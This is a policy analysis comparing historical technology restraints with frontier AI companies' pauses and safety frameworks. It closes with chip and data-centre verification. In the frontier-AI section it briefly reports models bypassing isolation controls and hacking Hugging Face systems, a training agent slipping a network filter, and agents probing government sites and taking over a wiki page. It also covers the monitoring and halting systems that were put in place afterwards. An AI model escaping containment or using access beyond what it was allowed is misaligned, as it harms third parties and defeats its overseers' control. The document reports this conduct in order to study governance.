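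## Which restraints lasted under commercial pressure

CFCs were already earning companies large profits when governments limited them. The restraints on human cloning, heritable editing and the three kinds of banned weapon faced weaker or later commercial pressure, so they provide less evidence about which restraints survive when people can make money by breaking them.

The table compares the six cases. The years run from the first cloned or edited human embryos for cloning and editing, and from the date the treaty came into force for the rest.

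| Case | Main mechanism | Commercial pressure | Years to first known breach | Did breaches spread? | Did the rule recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Norm, with patchy laws | Very weak | None confirmed in about 13 | No | Not yet tested |
| Heritable editing | Norm, with legal backstops | Weak until 2025, then growing | About 3 | No known copying | Yes at first; less secure since 2025 |
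| Nuclear weapons | Inspection of a scarce material | Weak for bombs, stronger for equipment | About 10 | To a few states, partly through Khan's network | Mostly; not in North Korea, unresolved in Iran |
| Chemical weapons | Inspection of stocks and factories | Weak for weapons, strong for ordinary chemicals | 7 at most | Repeated use by Syria, new allegations elsewhere | Partly |
| Biological weapons | Norm, and a treaty without inspectors | Weak | 0 | No known copying | Partly; nobody has verified it |
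| CFCs | Production limits, trade rules and air measurements | Strong | About 7 | Smuggling spread, then declined | Yes, after both large breaches |

One reading of this record has three premises:

1. Norms held longest where few people wanted the product.
2. Where private money arrived, norms survived with the help of legal backstops.
3. People also broke the limits that someone was checking, but others found those breaches more often and acted on them.

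If all three are right, restraining a profitable technology takes laws and a way to find breaches, as well as disapproval.

### Norms and demand

Cloning and heritable editing are the two most similar cases in the table. A small team with a fertility clinic could attempt either, and most of the profession disapproved of both. Hardly anyone would have paid for a clone, and the norm against cloning has no confirmed breach, while the norm against heritable editing lasted about three years.

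But customers did not cause the gene-editing breach. He Jiankui had no product to sell, and the families in his trial could have had healthy babies without him. Greely counts him among the ambitious young scientists who expect the world eventually to hail them as modern Galileos. By 2018 the first edited baby would bring a scientist more fame than the first cloned one, so "demand" has to include a scientist's wish for credit.

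The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from its first day, even though most generals thought germs were a poor weapon and the norm should have been easy to keep. One government with a large budget was enough to break it. Low demand therefore protects a norm only while nobody who can pay for the whole project wants the result. A billionaire who wanted a clone could likewise fund the work and break the norm against cloning.

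### Legal backstops and private money

No one is known to have imitated He in the eight years since his announcement, but for most of that time hardly any company was trying. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Bootstrap Bio was raising money, and other companies announced their plans later that year. The editing norm has therefore faced serious commercial pressure for only about 18 months, which limits how much the lack of imitators shows about the laws and licence terms that support it.

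Two of those companies have already failed. Bootstrap Bio said it had stopped operating in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed the following March. They cited money problems and internal conflict, according to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Neither reason is a legal one, but a company that cannot legally sell its product will struggle to raise money. The safety problems the Hastings Center stresses are another explanation.

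The companies' own behaviour is better evidence that the backstops matter, because companies would not look for ways round a rule that did not hinder them. Manhattan Genomics lobbied to change the FDA rider, and other founders discussed working abroad. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Cathy Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way round the federal bar. These laws let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. That route looks weak, because most of the laws cover only treatments that have passed a first safety trial, and the rider prevents such a trial.

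The norm against editing human embryos has weakened sooner where no law prohibits the work. No federal law stops privately funded American scientists from editing embryos in the laboratory. Alexis Komor told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work, and that Egli's team at Columbia may have broken it. The law may not be the only reason for the difference, because editing an embryo in a dish also offends fewer people than starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

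The polygraph, or lie detector, gives a cleaner test, because the same device was subject to different rules in courts and workplaces. John Larson, its inventor, first used it on a real crime in 1921. Soon afterwards a judge refused to admit a polygraph result in the murder trial of James Frye, and a federal court held that scientific evidence must rest on methods that scientists generally accept. That rule and repeated criticism from scientists largely kept the polygraph out of American courtrooms. Employers faced no such rule, and by 1983 examiners were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring outside the federal government, according to a congressional estimate cited by Issues in Science and Technology. Scientists had the same doubts about the device in both settings, but those doubts had little effect on the market until 1988, when Congress barred most private employers from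 using it. Employers may also have wanted something that judges did not, such as a way to frighten applicants into honesty.

### Finding breaches and answering them

Checking has a mixed record of finding breaches. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992, and air samples revealed the new CFC-11 production after about five years. But inspectors missed Iraq's uranium programme for roughly a decade. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which nobody inspected, ran for 14 years in breach of its treaty before a defector revealed it. These delays are consistent with the claim that checking helps, but they cannot show that a larger share of breaches is found with checking than without it, because nobody knows how many remain hidden.

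North Korea is the hardest case for the claim that others act on what they find. It tested its first bomb despite a warning 14 years earlier, whereas most of the illegal CFC-11 production stopped within about a year of its discovery. The foam makers involved were small firms that their government could close, but nobody could end North Korea's programme by force without risking a war. A government can usually close a company that breaks a limit, provided it wants the limit to hold.

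The quickest punishment was for breaking a norm. He Jiankui announced his embryo-editing work in November 2018, and 13 months later a court sentenced him to prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China could act quickly because he had made the work public. A clinic that wanted paying customers more than scientific credit would have good reason to keep such work secret.

### Encryption, where the thing controlled was information

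The American attempt to control encryption failed even though it had the force of law. Until the 1970s the Defense Department made and used almost all of the country's encryption products. Then academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to share a key, and computer networks gave businesses a reason to want it.

The National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. When that failed, it turned to arms export rules. Vermeer writes that the agency warned a professional society of engineers that a symposium on cryptography would violate those rules, and that the warning led to press coverage and hearings in Congress. In 1979 the NSA turned to persuasion, and its talks with universities produced the agreement on limited government review that held for a time.

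Over the next two decades, companies could not export strong encryption unless it met conditions such as key escrow, which keeps a copy of the decryption key for authorised requests. In the 1990s the usual limit for export was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations found one such key in eight days, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that weak.

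The rule was also hard to enforce because software isn't a physical object that officials could control. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Court cases over free speech further weakened the government's power to enforce the controls, and it later gave up most of them.

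Vermeer judges that the export controls very probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though not among determined users. The controls also did lasting damage, because engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding security holes linked to those options, in a radio system used by emergency services.

Nuclear history shows the same difference between information and materials within one technology. A 1946 American law made whole categories of nuclear knowledge secret from the moment of discovery. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, with help from spies. Bomb material, however, is still scarce 80 years later. Encryption was also far more profitable than the bomb, so its history cannot show how much of the failure to restrict it came from commercial pressure and how much from the ease of copying.

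### What scholars conclude from such comparisons

Vermeer's RAND study compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that governance works best when the people involved reach lasting agreement on norms, when there is something physical to control, and when government and industry cooperate. In this account, the pause on recombinant DNA succeeded because a small community was discussing a narrow question of safety. Heritable editing involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that experts could not settle.

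The internet differs from the other cases in that comparison because governments were mostly trying to spread it. Its engineers shared a norm of open standards and kept to it after the US government handed the main network to private companies in 1995. They once refused an American request to change their protocols to make lawful surveillance easier. But companies benefited from the norm, since a network that anyone could join brought them more customers. The internet is therefore weak evidence about norms that would reduce companies' sales.

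Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that rules made by professions and companies fail when the private reward for breaking them outweighs the social penalty. Such rules work when people agree on their purpose and value their standing among colleagues at least as much as profit or national security.

Their argument comes down to a comparison:

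expected penalty = chance of discovery × size of penalty

A company that expected to make $30 million from a breach, with an even chance of being caught, would be worse off on average only if getting caught led to a loss of more than $60 million. A fine like He's would hardly affect that calculation, though prison might. *Issues in Science and Technology* similarly concludes from history that researchers' voluntary pauses have rarely, if ever, been enough.

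These views can be reconciled if people's agreement to a restraint depends on how much they stand to lose by it, as the case of encryption suggests. Limits on encryption had the agreement that Vermeer considers essential, but lost it once businesses needed the product.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The six cases in the table fit a similar pattern, in which restraint lasted only where there was a substitute. Stem cells replaced cloned embryos in research, and testing embryos meets most of the medical need for editing them. The great powers that gave up chemical and biological weapons had nuclear weapons, and many other countries had a nuclear-armed ally. Industry had other chemicals to replace CFCs. Businesses that needed secure communication had no substitute for strong encryption.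 The three-premise argument leaves out substitutes, but they may explain as much of the record as norms or inspection do.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that complete bans on weapons, such as "no gas", have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on bombing cities. That is a bad sign for the editing norm, which forbids editing only for now, unlike the cloning norm, which is meant to be permanent. The report also finds that it made little difference whether an agreement was legally binding. This is weaker evidence against legal backstops than it seems, because it concerns states, often at war, that no court could punish, whereas a company can lose its licence and its directors can go to prison.

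### Objections to the comparison

**There are very few cases.** Only CFCs faced strong commercial pressure from the start, so much of the argument about profit rests on one chemical industry. A long period without failure is also weaker evidence of a strong norm than it seems. A norm with a 5% chance of failing each year would still have about an even chance of lasting 13 years. It is therefore unclear from the cloning record whether that norm is strong or has lasted through moderate luck. The evidence is too limited to estimate how likely any restraint is to hold.

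**Nobody can say from these cases how often norms survive commercial pressure.** People remember famous cases, and lists of failed restraints rarely include IVF. Many doctors and theologians opposed the technique before the first IVF birth in 1978, but healthy babies and eager patients soon weakened much of that opposition. The results also depend on how scholars define each case. Vermeer treats genetic engineering separately from biological weapons, so the Soviet scientists who used recombinant DNA to make germs more dangerous do not count against the success of the pause. The IVF example does support the narrower claim that demand weakens norms.

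Because the mechanisms were not assigned at random, the table cannot show that inspectors would have stopped the Soviet biological programme, or that a law would have saved a norm that failed. Governments chose to inspect uranium, which is easy to measure, rather than germs, which are hard to count. Laws may follow commercial pressure as well as resist it. It was easy to ban human cloning when no industry stood to lose money, so a ban can be a sign of weak demand more than a cause of restraint. Comparisons within one case, such as the polygraph in court and in hiring, or Moscow's conduct with and without chemical inspectors, are stronger evidence.

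A count of known breaches treats hidden ones as successes. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a clinic has secretly produced a clone, and that the world would have heard about half of such births, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 11%. If inspectors would have found nine out of ten, it should fall to about 2%. An absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence where there is inspection, so the number of known breaches can't be used to rank norms above inspection. This weakens the claim about cloning most, because the whole case for that norm is an absence of reports.

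**Military and commercial motives differ.** A state that wants a weapon fears for its security and may accept years of sanctions to get it. A company wants a profit, and a government can remove the profit or close the company. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even countries with no leading technology firms have imposed billion-dollar fines on multinationals. We can therefore learn little about the profit motive from most arms treaties. The remaining evidence comes from CFCs, the trade in centrifuge parts, encryption, the polygraph and the short commercial history of embryo editing. CFC makers and polygraph examiners kept selling until a law limited sales, and some traders in CFCs and centrifuge parts continued illegally. The embryo-editing companies have not yet had a product to sell.

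## What norms and voluntary pledges have done in frontier AI

Unlike the embryo-editing start-ups, frontier AI companies already sell products. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion between April and June 2026. The companies' voluntary pledges are therefore evidence of how well a norm restrains companies that could quickly make a lot of money by breaking it.

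### What companies and researchers have promised

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company will put in place before it does. Anthropic wrote the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to add stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied, and can change the text.

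Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to decide what level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025, but several missed the deadline. The commitments have no inspectors or penalties. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing a model weeks before its detailed safety report. Google said it had kept its promises.

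Other people have asked the companies to go further.

| Statement | What it asks for | Who signed | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That governments and others treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | It required no particular action |
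| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak | None adopted a ban |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the statement that contained no specific demands. Signing had little effect on what signatories did later. Musk, for example, launched xAI within months of calling for a pause.

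Some employees have refused to take part. In 2018 about 4,000 Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir and other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later released former staff from such agreements. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, also resigned in 2024 and joined Anthropic. Researchers who move between frontier companies may change how the work is done, but they do not reduce the number of people doing it.

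California, New York and the European Union have begun to back the frameworks with laws that require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company can also lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

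### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version without the commitment to pause. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

Anthropic could not tell when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

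Anthropic also cited competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Project Maven gives this argument some support, since Google's refusal mostly moved the work to other companies.

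The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets safety goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also requires a risk report every three to six months, sometimes with outside reviewers. Anthropic had published three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

The pause commitment lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never invoked it. The company says it met the policy's requirements for its existing models without undue burden, and that the requirements led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. It withdrew the part of the policy that might have stopped it from training. Agreement on restraint in encryption also lasted only until restraint became burdensome. Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, and a promise to pause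 matters only if rivals might keep training.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some had stopped trusting any laboratory's safety commitments. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

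Finnemore and Sikkink treat disapproval after a breach as one sign of a norm. But the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words without agreeing on what any company should refrain from doing.

### OpenAI pauses twice and shelves a model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts.

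On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". New systems monitored the models' internal activity and tool use, using roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

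OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, but its operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion and investors were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic, according to 刘. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, tested the company's framework. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the framework, and slowed development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The previous December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described "critical" as the level at which models are unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and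 within days it began releasing the model with stronger safeguards. The framework allows a release even at the highest level if OpenAI itself judges the safeguards sufficient.

The second pause followed another failure of containment. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident, but OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September.

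At the end of that month OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales of a better product while a rival held the lead.

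OpenAI also changed its procedures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case, the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI was training its models offline and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

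### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

Anthropic paused some training over the summer after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, but kept selling its current models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude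 model pretraining to January*.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, suggests that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers that estimate slightly too low.

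Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. If a rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would halve Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the model it starts training in January can use better methods than one started in November. The company may therefore give up much of its lead for a small gain in public safety. If every company paused both training and research, each would lose less ground to its rivals, and the pause would provide more time.

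Investors did not seem to mind the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

### Is a norm forming?

There is a good case that a norm of restraint is forming. Within four months, the two companies with the highest-ranked models had both delayed training, moved staff or computing power to safety, and publicly explained their decisions. Anthropic delayed a model even after withdrawing its promise to do so. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards. Pachocki also wants governments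 to make the companies' frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman told the council in September that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how such a norm could spread through hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that some candidates name a practice only to seem a good fit. He also objects that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes others to race too.

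The sceptical case is that the companies gave up little and decided everything themselves. The announced pauses lasted from days to weeks. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" in its safeguards. Both companies had slowed some work, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

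Outsiders also have trouble telling why a company paused. Readers quoted by 刘 called OpenAI's safety checks a black box and suggested that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for disappointing training runs. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

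Research on abandoned AI projects supports this caution. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports and sorted the reasons for dropping a system into six groups: ethics, feedback from staff or the public, technical problems, changing priorities within the organisation, lack of resources, and law. Several can apply at once. They also describe an earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, which examined 40 publicly known cases and found a common pattern of campaigns against an algorithm. But most of those systems were already in use, and outsiders could see their harms. Few outsiders can see a model in training, so they have less to campaign about. The frontier pauses would also not count as abandonment, because the companies meant to resume.

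Outsiders can check some of what AI companies do. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Evidence also emerged in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. In both cases the models had left traces on other people's computers, but a training run inside a data centre might not leave any. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could confirm a delay, but Anthropic gave them access voluntarily.

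The record best fits a narrow norm that a company should stop and investigate when its own containment fails. OpenAI followed it in August and September, and Anthropic over the summer. There is much less evidence of a norm against training a more capable model when nothing has gone wrong. The main example is Anthropic's delay, which is not yet over.

### Conditions that help and hurt

The size of frontier projects favours a norm because large projects are easier to leave short of staff, as the earlier calculation of defectors showed. Employees of AI companies also have influence because they are hard to replace. Siddiqui links Altman's talk of a joint pause in September to resignations and warnings from former researchers, and to the security incidents.

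Automation is eroding that advantage. By mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to Kahn. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, which OpenAI does not claim, about 73 people working with agents could do the work of 300. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, an AI company could continue its work even if many of its staff quit on moral grounds.

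Frontier AI offers a quicker profit than any of the earlier technologies restrained mainly by norms. Companies can sell a new model within months of training it, and their investors expect them to.

Rivalry between countries makes refusal even harder. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, but said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. An engineer who believes a pause would help a hostile government can see continuing as the moral choice, as many Soviet scientists saw their work on germ weapons.

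Lifland draws a different conclusion from Amodei. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that the offer of an agreement was serious. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

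The companies also haven't agreed on a specific act to forbid. According to Axios, all the frontier companies have signed a letter on "pacing the frontier", but a company can claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed. Opponents of human cloning could point to a definite act, placing a cloned embryo in a womb. AI is far from having such a clear line, as Anthropic's difficulty in deciding whether its own models had crossed a danger line shows.

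### Which act could carry a stigma

"Building superintelligence" would be a poor choice of forbidden act, even though many people oppose it, because it describes a result and a team may not know in advance which training run would produce it. Professional disapproval works better against acts that people can recognise when asked to do them.

Starting an undeclared training run comes closer to an act that could carry a stigma. If developers had to declare every run above a compute threshold, an engineer would know whether the company had declared a given run. People who disagree about the dangers of AI could still agree that hiding a large run is wrong. Companies would also be less tempted to break the rule, because they could train the same model lawfully by declaring it. European law already partly supports such a rule, since developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose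 model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute. But the stigma would not stop any run that a company was willing to declare.

Pachocki and Amodei both worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do much of the work of building their successors and progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. A stigma on automating AI research without oversight would address this danger, but the line is hard to draw. Amodei notes that companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as making chips run calculations more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model might design and train its successor with no human involved. Most of the industry's work lies between these extremes and is moving towards full automation.

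Amodei proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. An employee could tell that a colleague had used the model too early, because a date is easier to recognise than a degree of autonomy.

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that this rule would gain more time than the delay in pretraining. If a company kept to it through the whole period of rapid automation, the 14-day wait would push back full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push it back by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland wants longer waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing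 to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström regards 14 days as absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

The rule also has gaps. Anthropic's version forbids only research aimed at improving capabilities, so its staff could still use a new model for safety work. But a method for making a model more reliable may also make it more capable, so someone would have to decide which experiments counted as capabilities research. The norm against heritable editing has the same weakness, since it permits laboratory research on embryos.

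Neither stigma exists yet. No professional body licenses AI researchers, so none can bar them from practicing for helping with a hidden training run, and a researcher fired by one company may find work at another. An employee could report a hidden run, but outsiders would need records of how the company had used its chips to confirm the report.

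## Chips, data centres and inspection as a means of limiting AI training

An engineer's report of a hidden training run would be easier to confirm if inspectors already knew how many advanced chips the company had, where they were and what they had been computing. Plans for verifying a limit on AI start with hardware because frontier training needs a lot of it and few companies can make it.

### Who makes the chips

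Nvidia designs AI chips to sell, while Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centres. All three rely on TSMC in Taiwan, which does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

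Memory and packaging plants would be better places to count AI chips than processor lines. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Phones and ordinary computers take much of the remaining processor production. An inspector at a packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI chips, while one on a processor line would also see many companies' products that are unrelated to AI.

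Epoch AI estimates from company accounts and other records that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, roughly half of them Nvidia's. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the current pace, nine months of sales add about as much computing power as all earlier sales combined.

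The United States already uses this chokepoint against China. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then loosened them later that year. It also restricts sales of memory and chipmaking machines, as do several allies. In 2026 Nvidia obtained licences to sell China the more powerful H200, but Tom's Hardware reported that none of the chips had shipped. American rules required buyers to use them inside China, but Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

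Export controls restrict who can own chips, but not what the owners train. A limit on frontier training would have to bind the American companies that own or rent most of the hardware, and no export rule does that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used their chips, it could replace some export bans on whole countries and let its companies sell more.

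### Data centres visible from space

AI chips draw about 1,000 watts each at full load, so a large cluster needs its own substation and extensive cooling equipment. The site with the most power in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Together, the world's AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

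Epoch AI found that sites of this size take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so a rival government would have time to notice one. But the power capacity of the largest site at any given time has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity has doubled every seven months because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about data centres without permission. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images, building permits and company statements to map 86 sites, which it estimates hold 44% of the world's AI computing power (*AI data centers*). One of them is Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power supply of 170 megawatts. Epoch AI is a small research group working from public information,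 and governments have better satellites.

### Chips compared with bomb material

The comparison with nuclear safeguards, on which many AI proposals draw, works well for production and badly for almost everything that happens afterwards.

| Feature | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants | One dominant fabricator, one maker of the key machine, three main memory makers |
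| Counting | By weight, with measurement error | One by one, with serial numbers |
| Amount that matters | About 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium, fixed by physics | Unknown, and falling as methods improve |
| Physical traces | Radiation and telltale particles | Heat, power use and large buildings |
| After use | The bomb consumes it | The chips are free for another run, and the weights can be copied |
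| Ordinary uses | Few, and power stations mostly use uranium far below weapons grade | Chatbots, web search, medical research, banking and most other AI services |

Counting favours chips, since an inspector can count 10,000 of them exactly.

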